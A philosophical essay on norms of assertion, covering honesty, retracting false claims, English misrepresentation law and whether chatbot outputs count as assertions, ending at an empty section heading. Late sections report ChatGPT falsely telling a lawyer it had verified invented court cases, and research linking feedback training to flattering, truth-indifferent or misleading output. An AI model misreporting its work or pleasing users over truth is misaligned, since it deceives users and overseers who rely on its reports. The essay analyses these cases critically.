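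Neither definition makes the woman with the stolen cat a liar. She thought she knew the answer, so she did not know that it was false or that she lacked knowledge. Benton also defends the knowledge norm, so in his view she broke the rule of assertion, but she did not lie, because a liar breaks the rule knowingly.

### Ideal honesty

Dougherty is the only author considered here who finds any fault with the honesty of her answer, and the fault is slight. He accepts that an honest statement can be false, but argues that the best honest statements are true.

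1. A statement is honest only if the speaker intends to express the truth.
2. Honest statements therefore aim at truth by their nature, as beliefs do.
3. If things of a certain kind aim at something by their nature, the ones that achieve it are better examples of that kind.
4. So the best honest statements express the truth.

He adds that we want other people to be honest mainly because we want to find out about the world, not just about what is in their minds. On his view, the woman was *completely* honest, because she was as honest as she could be in the circumstances, but not *ideally* honest. He compares her case with self-control. A person who knows he would buy unhealthy food if he entered a shop can show complete self-control by staying outside, but someone with ideal self-control could go in and resist.

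The comparison does not really help Dougherty. The two shoppers differ in self-control, but there is no such difference between the woman and her equally careful neighbour, whose cat was at home. If thieves had chosen the neighbour's house instead, the two women would have swapped places in his ranking without either of them changing.

The third step is also doubtful. Generous acts aim at benefiting someone, but if a donor's cheque is lost in the post, her gift is less useful than one that arrives, not less generous. Similarly, the neighbour's answer was more useful to her friend and, if Marsili is right that assertions aim at truth, achieved its aim, but this doesn't show that the neighbour was more honest.

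On a stricter account, no false statement is honest. Dougherty describes such a view but does not hold it, and Iris Murdoch is the only philosopher he knows of who has defended any account that ties honesty to the facts. If the strict account were right, neither "I have a cat at home" nor "I have no cat at home" would have been an honest answer from the woman. She could have answered honestly only by hedging, although she had no more reason to hedge than anyone else with a pet.

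So a speaker can break a factive norm honestly, as the woman did if there is such a norm, or comply with the truth norm dishonestly, as the would-be liar did. Breaking the justification norm need not be dishonest either, since Colin had poor reasons for what he said about his roof but may still have been honest. Only the belief norm is closely tied to honesty, and Graham calls it an honesty norm. He suggests that a community might enforce it strongly and a justification norm less strongly. Williams similarly says that people who have given their word can expect recriminations "certainly" if they were insincere, "probably" if they were careless and "possibly" if they were merely wrong.

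According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. L. Austin compared a lie with a promise that the speaker has no intention of keeping. The man whose car broke down on the way to the airport had meant to keep his promise, so he broke it without being dishonest. If assertion has a factive norm, the woman likewise broke that norm without being dishonest.

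## What does the speaker owe once the error is known?

When the woman gets home, she finds a broken window and no cat. She now knows that what she told her friend is false, and most people would expect her to tell her friend so, whether or not they think she broke a rule by saying it. Some philosophers think truth matters to assertion mainly at this later stage. They compare an assertion to a guarantee, where the important question is what the speaker must do if the claim turns out to be false.

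### Retract it, or defend it

Michael Dummett thought that a full explanation of truth must describe what people do when they make assertions. *Falsity and Retraction* (Marques 2024) quotes his remark that when an assertion proves incorrect, there is a well-defined consequence, "namely that the speaker must withdraw it".

John MacFarlane addresses this with two rules. One is a version of the truth norm, for making assertions. The other says roughly that a speaker must retract an assertion if it turns out not to be true. The full retraction rule is more complicated because MacFarlane thinks some claims are true from one standpoint and untrue from another. In a passage that Kneer and Marsili quote, he recalls telling his mother as a boy that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, and he would take the remark back if someone reminded him of it. His full rule therefore requires a speaker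 to retract a claim that is untrue from her current standpoint. The rough version is enough for our case because a cat's location does not depend on anyone's standpoint.

Taken literally, the rule required the woman to retract her claim as soon as she made it, because it was already false, even though she had no idea that anything was wrong. MacFarlane could say that she had an excuse until she got home, but that would reopen the dispute about excuses. The rule is more plausible if the duty begins when the speaker learns of the error or has good reason to suspect it.

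According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Rescorla thinks that norms govern only how a speaker responds when someone challenges an assertion. The speaker must then either defend it or retract it. On this view, if the friend hears about the burglary and asks the woman about it, the woman must retract her claim because she can't defend it, but she did nothing wrong in making it.

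On this view, someone who asserts a mere hunch does nothing wrong either, at least until someone challenges them. Yet few of Kneer's participants accepted Carlos's assertion of a hunch about the airport gate, though nobody had challenged him. The people who most need a correction are also often the least likely to ask for one. A buyer who believes Ruth, the careful seller whose surveyor missed a crack, has no reason to challenge her about the roof. If Ruth then discovers the leak, a rule about challenges does not require her to tell the buyer.

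Robert Brandom's account helps explain why withdrawal matters to people besides the speaker. He holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and authorises her hearers to assert whatever follows from it. If the friend tells someone else about the cat and is asked how she knows, she can refer the question to the woman. Once the woman withdraws her claim, the friend can no longer do this.

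### Does the duty show that the claim was improper?

A speaker may have to take back a false claim even if she wasn't wrong to make it. Similarly, a manufacturer who guarantees a washing machine for five years must repair it if it breaks down in the third, but that doesn't mean it was wrong to sell the machine. The duty to repair it comes from a commitment that continues after the sale.

Weather forecasts work similarly. Suppose a forecaster has good data, correctly follows a well-tested procedure and announces in the evening that tomorrow will be dry. Overnight, a band of rain moves faster than any model predicted. When she sees it on the radar at five in the morning, she must change the forecast, because people are about to leave home without coats. But there is nothing she should have done differently the evening before.

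If she had instead given a 90 per cent chance of dry weather, the rain would not even show that she had said something false, since it should rain after about one in ten such forecasts. She would still have to update the forecast, so a duty to revise what one has said can arise even if the original statement was neither false nor improper.

Marques makes a related point about Dummett's principle. Even if speakers must retract every false assertion, not every assertion they retract has to be false. For example, a person might say there is a gas station around the corner and then realise that her hearer will assume it is open. She may take the remark back even though it is true.

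Smith, following Jonathan Kvanvig, distinguishes two kinds of retraction. A speaker who says "I take it back" may mean merely that she no longer stands by the claim, while one who says "I never should have said that" criticises herself for having made it. Smith argues that the milder kind is impossible under the knowledge norm. To take back his claim about the red couch without criticising himself, he would have to think that he knew its colour until Bruce mentioned the red light, and that he no longer knows it. But anything that makes him doubt the colour also makes him doubt that he ever knew it. He can, however, coherently think that his belief was justified until Bruce spoke and is not now.

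A defender of the knowledge norm can answer that a speaker can take a claim back without expressing any view about whether it was proper to make it. A speaker may also have known the claim and then lost that knowledge by trusting someone who misled him. If Bruce is lying about the light, Smith knew that the couch was red, but on a common view he stops knowing it when he trusts Bruce. So the milder retraction is sometimes the right one even under the knowledge norm, though the speaker cannot tell when.

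This reply does not help with a speaker who has learned that her claim was false. The knowledge norm implies that the forecaster should admit she ought not to have said it would be dry, yet "I take it back, but I was right to say it on the data I had" sounds like a complete answer. Her critic will treat the second half of that answer as an excuse. The duty to withdraw doesn't decide between the knowledge norm and the justified-belief norm, because both can explain it. Once the woman has seen the broken window, she neither knows nor justifiably believes that her cat is at home, so she would violate both norms by standing by her claim.

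### What do people think a speaker must take back?

Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested judgments about retraction in two experiments. In one experiment, 82 participants considered a case in which one expert says that a man called Fat Tony is dead and another says only that he might be. New evidence then shows that he is alive, and both experts say "I was wrong". Participants agreed that the first expert was right to say this, but gave the second a rating near the middle of a seven-point scale.

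The other experiment had 159 participants and used one of MacFarlane's examples. Sally considers all her information and concludes that there is no way to know for sure whether Joe is in Boston. She then says "Joe is in Boston" in one version and "Joe might be in Boston" in the other. George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Knobe and Yalcin asked some participants whether what Sally said was false, and others whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back. When Sally had said "Joe is in Boston", the two groups agreed about equally strongly. When she had said "Joe might be in Boston", participants strongly agreed that she could appropriately take it back, but those asked whether it was false were much less inclined to agree. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that a speaker who retracts something may mainly be asking others to stop taking it for granted in the conversation.

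But Sally's flat claim was unwarranted, since she made it just after concluding that she couldn't know. Some participants may have thought she should take it back because she should never have said it.

MacFarlane's rule also says that a speaker *must* retract, not merely that retracting is appropriate. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, compared the two wordings and found that people think retracting such "might" claims is appropriate but not required. Marques found the same among English speakers in the United States and Spanish speakers in Spain. The results for claims about taste were even less favourable to MacFarlane. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, ran three experiments with over 740 participants. In one story, five-year-old John says that fish sticks are delicious, and twenty years later he no longer likes them. Participants disagreed with the claims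 that his childhood remark was false and that he was required to take it back.

These are serious problems for MacFarlane's account of taste and possibility, but they matter less for the stolen cat. Most participants thought John had said nothing false, so he had no error to correct, whereas the woman's claim was false from the start. "Required" is also a strong word for a conversational duty. Many people would deny that a dinner guest is required to thank the host, though there is plainly a norm that guests should.

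Whether the speaker made the claim in public may also matter. Kneer and Marsili describe a 2023 study by Almagro and colleagues about claims such as "Luka is a lousy basketball player", made before Luka won an award as the NBA's best young player. Participants agreed somewhat that the speaker needed to retract the claim, and agreed more if the speaker had made it in public. Kneer and Marsili suspect that participants were partly objecting to the public abuse of a capable sportsman.

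Kneer and Marsili conclude that retracting a false claim is appropriate, because the claim failed to achieve its aim, but not required, because the speaker broke no norm. The second conclusion assumes that only breaking a norm can create a duty to retract. The faulty washing machine is a counterexample, since the manufacturer must repair it even though selling it broke no rule.

### Withdrawing, correcting, apologising and compensating

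Egan (2023), in *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, asks whether retraction is a separate kind of speech act or always a form of something more familiar, such as denying the earlier claim, criticising it or apologising for it. The stolen cat example suggests that retraction at least differs from denial. Suppose the woman hears on her way home that there has been a break-in on her street. She can phone her friend and retract her claim by saying "Don't rely on what I told you about the cat", but she can't deny the claim until she gets home and finds out whether the cat is gone.

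Kukla's *The Ethics of Retraction* describes retracting as undoing the main effect of an earlier speech act and giving up one's claim to it. A person apologises to someone in particular, but cannot retract an assertion for one listener while still relying on it with others. Retracting also does not restore the earlier situation. For example, researchers often keep citing scientific articles after journals have retracted them.

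Different mistakes need different remedies. If you have given someone terrible advice that led to harm, Kukla thinks you should apologise and help repair the damage, and that saying "Never mind, I take back that advice" would not be enough. If you have falsely accused someone, an apology without a retraction leaves the accusation in place, so you must withdraw it and make sure that others hear and believe the withdrawal.

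Compensation needs further justification. Schechter's local guide sent passers-by along a street that, unknown to him, had closed that morning. If they come back, he should give them a better route, and he will probably say he is sorry. But making him pay for a train they missed would be excessive, because he took reasonable care and was doing them a favour. The case for payment would be stronger if he had been careless or had charged them for the directions.

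Like Brown and Kvanvig, Pruss (2010) uses apologies as evidence against the knowledge norm. This argument is most convincing when the claim is true. If a man tells his friend the correct time and later learns that he read it from a stopped clock, he seems to owe his friend no apology, although he asserted something he did not know.

### Three grades of misrepresentation

In English contract law, a misrepresentation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract. The law divides misrepresentations into fraudulent, negligent and innocent ones, and has developed separate remedies for falsehood, carelessness and dishonesty.

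The leading case on fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company stated in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. But it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which the directors had assumed would be a formality. The Board refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and a shareholder sued the directors. The House of Lords held that they had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they had said. A false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true.

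Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a person whose false statement led to a contract must pay damages for the resulting loss, even without fraud, unless he proves that he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it up to the time of the contract. If he proves this, the misrepresentation is innocent, but the other party may still ask for rescission, which means undoing the contract so that each side gives back what it received. When there was no fraud, a court may award damages instead.

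The three sellers with leaking roofs fit these grades well, if we suppose that what they said persuaded their buyers.

| Grade | State of the speaker | Seller | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | does not believe the statement, or does not care whether it is true | Moira, if she did not really believe the roof was sound | rescission and damages |
| Negligent | believes it without reasonable grounds | Colin, or Moira if she had forgotten the damp patch | rescission and damages |
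| Innocent | believes it on reasonable grounds | Ruth | rescission, or damages in its place |

Ruth was honest and careful, but she may still have to take back the house and return the money. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), Sir George Jessel explained that a person should not keep a benefit he obtained by a statement he now admits is false. This reason applies even if he did nothing wrong when he made the statement.

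Courts separate carelessness from dishonesty less neatly when they calculate damages. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal held that damages under the 1967 Act should follow the generous measure used for fraud, so Colin might owe as much as a liar would. Lawyers have often criticised that decision. These rules also concern who should bear a loss, not what one may assert. The woman's friend signed no contract and lost nothing, so she has no legal remedy.

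### When does silence become dishonest?

If Ruth finds water in the attic a week before the buyer signs and keeps quiet, she loses her defence under the 1967 Act, because she no longer believes the statement she honestly made. Lord Blackburn said in *Brownlie v Campbell* (1880) that a person who discovers that his honest statement was untrue cannot honestly stay silent while the other party goes on relying on it.

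The same duty can arise even if the statement was true when it was made. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor who was selling his practice told the buyers in January that it brought in £2,000 a year, which was correct. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed in May he had lost most of his patients. He had not told them, and the Court of Appeal allowed them to set the contract aside. He had to correct his earlier statement because the buyers were still relying on it.

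Outside contracts, silence is not a lie on the traditional definition, because the silent person makes no statement. But honesty also covers what people convey, and someone who leaves an earlier claim uncorrected can convey that she still stands by it. Suppose the woman's friend offers to feed the cat. If the woman thanks her and doesn't mention the burglary, because she would like someone to water the plants, she is being dishonest. She knows that her friend still believes the claim, and she could easily correct it but prefers not to. If the burglary has made her forget the conversation, she isn't being dishonest. She also doesn't have to track down everyone she has ever told about the cat.

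Repeating the claim is worse than leaving it uncorrected. Smith imagines ignoring Bruce's warning about the red light and telling another friend that he is thinking of buying "that red couch". This time Bruce can fairly object that Smith has no reason to believe the couch is red, and Smith agrees that he should admit he ought not to have said it.

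## Do the outputs of language models count as assertions?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model set up for conversation. Developers first train the model on a vast collection of human writing to predict the next word or part of a word. At this stage it will continue a ghost story as readily as an encyclopedia entry. They then fine-tune it by training it on examples of good answers and adjusting it to produce more of the answers that people or automatic checks score highly. After fine-tuning, it typically responds to a factual question with a declarative sentence, which is usually true.

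Suppose a man asks a chatbot when the pharmacy on his street closes. It retrieves the pharmacy's website, which the pharmacist updated that morning, and displays "The pharmacy is open until eight today." But a pipe burst an hour earlier, and the pharmacist locked up. The sentence is false, but the evidence for it is about as good as the woman's evidence that she had a cat at home. Norms of assertion apply only to assertions, so we need to know whether anyone asserted the sentence.

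*Chatting with Bots* (Iwan Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, since people keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough. Second, chatbots seem to perform different kinds of speech act, since we object to a false sentence in an answer but not in a story we asked for. Third, they behave like people who make assertions, in that they give reasons for what they have said, mostly avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it was wrong.

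The traditional argument against machine assertion is that asserting requires certain mental states. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion is "tied to the notion of deciding to say something" that may or may not match what one believes. Even a liar has a belief, which the lie hides. Other philosophers require intentions, so ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand have not said anything. If chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, they have not said anything either when they produce sentences.

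### A speaker with something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, start instead from the role of assertion in a community. They hold that to make assertions, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. A model with only the initial training fails this requirement because its outputs function as likely continuations. A model fine-tuned for correctness may pass. But they also hold that the people who deal with a speaker must be able to sanction it, which requires that they keep track of its credibility, that it is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for it.

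People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to such judgments. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail only the last condition, because they have no interests. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism but does not seem to assert anything.

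The thermometer example doesn't show that making assertions requires having interests. As Williams and Bayne point out, a thermometer also cannot defend its readings or switch from reporting to storytelling, and if it could, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing. It is also unclear why a sanction has to hurt. People dislike losing their reputation, so they take more care next time. If criticism leads to retraining that makes a chatbot more accurate without hurting it, the criticism has had much the same effect.

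### Someone else's assertion

Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that the responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the request she makes is really his. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel applied the idea in 2022 to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department stands behind whatever the system issues, so the system speaks for it.

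This works well for the police, but no one at the chatbot's developer had any view about the pharmacy, and the company has not promised to vouch for every sentence the chatbot generates. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty. Some proxies read out a script, in which case the person who sent them makes the assertion. Others, like a press officer, decide what to say, and they make their own assertions about what their employer thinks. A chatbot composes its answers, so it looks more like the press officer, but then it needs the abilities that the proxy theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

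Sometimes the user makes the assertion. An estate agent who pastes a chatbot's description of a house into an advertisement asserts the claims in it. If she hasn't checked them, she is in much the same position as Colin, who never looked at his roof.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy theory fails for advanced chatbots and that the commitments belong to the chatbot itself. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, complaining to Amazon makes no sense, because Amazon neither controlled nor could have predicted that sentence, and mistakes are part of how the product learns. An assertion commits someone to its truth, and the commitment is owed to the particular person who heard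 it. The only candidate for holding that commitment here is Alexa, which does not seem capable of owing anybody anything. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that they don't speak and that we have no words for what they do.

Löhr relies heavily on our inability to describe conversations with chatbots without words like "said" and "promised". But we also say that a clock "says" 4.35, and nobody thinks the clock has made a commitment. His case for excusing Amazon also depends on the product continuing to change after it is sold, and it is weaker for a chatbot whose developer can correct it. The developer might owe the man a correction or a better product without having asserted anything about the pharmacy, as the maker of a faulty washing machine owes a repair.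 Perhaps, then, no one owed him the truth about the closing time.

### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, because most theories of meaning require a speaker who has intentions or follows conventions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends a similar conclusion. Mallory explains conversations with chatbots as a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a fictional character who speaks.

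Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, but Mallory thinks she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed that the program was a person, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night.

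Make-believe can also teach us facts. If someone tells you to picture Italy as a boot and says that Crotone is on the arch, you learn roughly where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we learn in a similar way from chatbots and pocket calculators, whose marks we treat as answers to our questions. What we can learn depends on how reliably the device produces the right marks.

Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot just a more convincing calculator, although it seems closer to a human speaker in substance as well as appearance. The comparison with calculators also casts doubt on the idea that users engage in make-believe. Someone who adds up a bill on a calculator does not seem to be pretending, and if she does not need to pretend, the man looking for a pharmacy may not need to either.

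### Half an assertion

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who, when asked what she did today, says "zoo!" She only partly understands the word, other people's minds and the rules of conversation, so it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She is on the way to being an asserter, as a child who manages a few steps is on the way to being a walker. Chatbots have a different mixture of abilities from toddlers, and Williams and Bayne do not claim that chatbots are closer to full assertion.

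Green and Michel deny that anything can be a speech act to some degree, and it does sound odd to say that someone has half promised to come to dinner. But the abilities behind promising and asserting clearly develop gradually, and there need not be a particular day on which a child makes her first real assertion. A more serious problem is that the proposal doesn't settle which norms apply to a proto-asserter, or how strictly. The example of the toddler suggests an answer, since her parents correct her but do not blame her when she calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur.

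### Respect for the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots cannot assert at all, even if they are reliable and have beliefs.

1. When assertion works as it should, the speaker cooperates with the hearer, which involves giving proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation. Almotahari calls this discursive respect.
2. Anyone who receives this respect in a shared project owes it in return.
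3. Nobody owes it to a chatbot. If you walk away while a friend is in mid-sentence, you owe her an apology, but you can close the browser while a chatbot is in mid-sentence and owe it nothing.
4. So chatbots do not have discursive respect for us.
5. To assert something is to use one's ability to pass on knowledge cooperatively, so chatbots cannot assert.

He accepts that we may gain knowledge from a chatbot as we do from a clock, or as monkeys do from one another's alarm calls. He also reserves the word "assertion" for the kind of speech he describes, so someone who uses the word more broadly doesn't necessarily disagree with him.

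Almotahari accepts that step 2 has exceptions. We can have discursive respect for a small child who owes us none, because we are looking after the child. Perhaps chatbots are another exception, and we owe them nothing because our rudeness can't harm them. Almotahari suggests that the duty depends on vulnerability to that kind of harm. But then closing the browser shows only that rudeness can't harm the chatbot, not that the chatbot ignores what we want to know. Like Butlin and Viebahn, he needs a further reason to think that only a vulnerable speaker can assert.

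### Do language models have beliefs?

The older objection that chatbots believe nothing has become harder to sustain. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus defends it by saying that a chatbot models only discourse, not the world the discourse is about. Researchers had found that a small model trained on records of the board game Othello represents the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's model of a game would still be a small part of its model of everything people write, including commentary on Shakespeare's *Othello*, which could cause it to make mistakes.

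That explains why chatbots make mistakes, but it doesn't show that they have no beliefs, since people's beliefs also come partly from what others have written. There is also more direct evidence. Williams and Bayne report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. So the patterns affected the models' behavior, as beliefs affect people's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Slocum and colleagues later found that fine-tuning can implant new "beliefs" that behave much like genuine knowledge, though ones that contradict basic facts about the world remain fragile.

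Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied behaviour instead. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number from a model's responses to some of the prompts, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

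On one influential view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. By that standard, the most capable models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. Someone who thinks belief also requires consciousness will not be persuaded, but they need to argue for that requirement.

It is less clear what has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's apparent beliefs change as it reasons through a problem, so two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs. A chatbot may also play a character, such as a medieval astronomer who says that the sun goes round the earth, and we wouldn't count that as the chatbot's own view. This also matters for sanctions, because if the speaker is the chatbot in one particular conversation, retraining comes too late to affect it and changes only later speakers.

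A model could have beliefs without understanding that assertions are supposed to express them. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, using sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models mostly rejected such sentences when a speaker, Robin, sincerely asserted them. When Robin instead read the first half from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 for models that did not. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So most of the models distinguished asserting something from reading it aloud.

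Zheng and colleagues also asked what Robin could say. When her evidence showed that something was true but she believed it was false, the models had her say it was false. This fits a belief norm and is the opposite of what Stella did when she taught evolution. But the models did not apply the same rules when interpreting someone else's remark. Some of them named Moore in over 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models can identify such sentences as defective but have not learned a rule that speakers must follow. A person could pass a philosophy exam on assertion with the same knowledge, but most people follow the norm without having heard of Moore.

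There is less evidence about intentions. Williams and Bayne cite a 2023 study that found internal states corresponding to tasks, such as translating into Spanish. Researchers could start or stop a task by manipulating the corresponding state. These states guide behaviour somewhat as intentions do, but they fall well short of an intention to tell a particular man when a pharmacy closes.

None of this evidence shows that chatbots have interests. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the prompts set the stakes by specifying the payoffs of a bet or how bad it would be to miss a sick patient. A model can act on stakes given in a prompt without having anything at stake itself. Butlin and Viebahn's objection therefore withstands this evidence better than Magnus's, provided that assertion requires interests.

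### Who broke a norm?

These theories imply different verdicts on the false answer about the pharmacy. The table covers the case where the answer had enough support to satisfy a justification norm.

| Theory | Who asserted it? | Who broke a factive norm? | Who broke a justification norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions required | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Proxy assertion | the company, if it stands behind the answer | the company | nobody |
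| Make-believe | a fictional character | the character, within the fiction | nobody |
| Proto-assertion | the chatbot, in part | the chatbot, in part | nobody |
| Discursive respect required | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Chatbot's own commitment | the chatbot | the chatbot | nobody |

If the norm of assertion requires only good reasons, nobody broke it on any of these theories. The dispute about machine assertion therefore matters to this case only if assertions must be true.

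A defender of a factive norm would normally add that the speaker has an excuse. A company that had tested its product carefully could have one. Excusing the chatbot is odder, because an excuse removes blame and it isn't clear that anyone could blame a chatbot. In Littlejohn's terms, a chatbot looks more like a small child, who is exempt, than like the woman with the stolen cat.

If chatbots make assertions but believe nothing, every answer they give would break the knowledge norm, even a correct one, because knowledge requires belief. Every answer would also break the belief norm. Lackey's norm might not forbid them all, because she allows speakers like Stella to assert what they don't believe. Anyone who thinks that chatbots make assertions, and that their well-supported answers are mostly proper, must either credit them with beliefs or reject norms that require belief.

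These difficulties do not arise if the man tells a neighbour that the pharmacy is open until eight. He has asserted it and believes it, and he is in the same position as the woman who said she had a cat at home.

### Is it all bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's false claims better than "lie" or "hallucination" does, because the program is designed to produce text that looks like a statement of fact but cannot be concerned with truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is up to. Hard bullshit is close to Frankfurt's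 remark, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter need not deceive us about the facts but does try to deceive us about "his enterprise".

A 2023 case that Magnus describes shows why the word seemed apt. Two lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

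*Chatbot apologies* (2025) notes that calling chatbot output bullshit fits well with denying that chatbots can make genuine assertions. Almotahari thinks the label may be too generous, since a human bullshitter at least understands how truth ought to govern what he says. This is a good objection to the charge of hard bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive, but soft bullshit requires only that the sentence be produced without regard for the truth.

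Whether further training changes this depends on what the training rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index of indifference to truth and found that training on human feedback was associated with more indifference, including more statements that were true but misleading. *The Polite Liar* (2025) offers the explanation that such training rewards pleasing the user. A model may then say "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. But developers can also reward answers for being correct or for matching a source, and then truth helps determine which habits the model keeps.

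Hicks and his co-authors could reply that the developers, not the program, care about truth in this case. That may be right, but whether a sentence is soft bullshit doesn't depend on who cares about truth. Marks and Tegmark found that altering a model's internal record of what is true alters its output, so that record helps to produce its sentences. Magnus's claim that a chatbot's sentences "could not be anything besides bullshit" is therefore too strong. The chatbot in the pharmacy example gave eight o'clock because the website listed that time, and it would have given seven if the website had listed seven. The same program might still produce bullshit a minute later by inventing a court case.

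## Which standard should a machine's claims meet?

Developers, users and courts can hold a chatbot's claims to a standard without first deciding whether they are assertions, just as people expect a station clock to show the right time although it asserts nothing. The candidate standards resemble the norms for human speakers. A truth standard rules out every false claim, and a standard of adequate support rules out claims that the available information does not support well enough. A sincerity standard requires a system to present as fact only what it represents internally as true. A calibration standard applies to claims as a group. For example, about 90 per cent of the claims a system makes with 90 per cent confidence should be true.

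The chatbot said the pharmacy closed at eight o'clock, when a burst pipe had already closed it. This answer fails the truth standard. It had adequate support, because the pharmacist had updated the website that morning, and it was sincere if the model represented it as true. Calibration can't be assessed from a single answer.

### Truthful AI and honest AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthful systems, which state only what is true, from honest systems, which state only what they believe. We test whether a system is truthful by comparing its statements with the world, but to test whether it is honest, we have to compare them with its beliefs.

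They thought that society should enforce truthfulness, partly because beliefs are hard to identify. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might deliberately make its beliefs unreadable. A complicated product may also have no single believer. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, we might say the company has lied although she has not. A product made of many interacting systems could mislead people in a similar way.

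An honesty rule could encourage delusion. If training rewards a system for asserting a profitable falsehood and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs, the system can do well on both counts by coming to believe the falsehood. This resembles Moira's staying out of her attic, except that the avoidance comes from the training process.

The rule Evans and colleagues proposed forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Despite its name, the rule does not require truth. They say it would be unfair to penalise a system for a false statement if all the information at the time pointed to its being true. The pharmacy answer therefore does not break this rule. They would require care in the hope of getting more truth, so their position is close to Marsili's view that truth is the aim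 of assertion and not its rule.

Their test of care is stricter than it first appears, because it does not depend on the abilities of the system that made the statement. Otherwise companies could escape blame by releasing weak systems. In their example, an AI salesman claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. Evaluators could show this was negligent by putting other sales systems in the same position and finding that almost all made more accurate claims or admitted they did not know. Evaluators would also take into account any information that the developer should have supplied. If the pharmacy chatbot had relied on a three-year-old copy of the website because its developer had never refreshed it, the developer would be responsible for the error.

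Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could reverse the penalty for a statement that later turns out to be true. This fits badly with a standard of support, because it would spare a system a penalty for a wild guess that happened to be right, although the guess was just as careless as a wrong one. The suggestion makes sense only if the rule is meant to reduce the number of falsehoods and carelessness matters because it causes them.

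They also doubt that any system can avoid negligent falsehoods on every possible input, so for the worst case they propose a more modest guarantee, that a system should never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. An evaluator could test this by asking follow-up questions after each false answer and checking whether the system changes its position when the evidence contradicts it. ChatGPT would have failed this test in 2023, when it told a lawyer that it had found its invented court cases in legal databases.

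### What developers ask for

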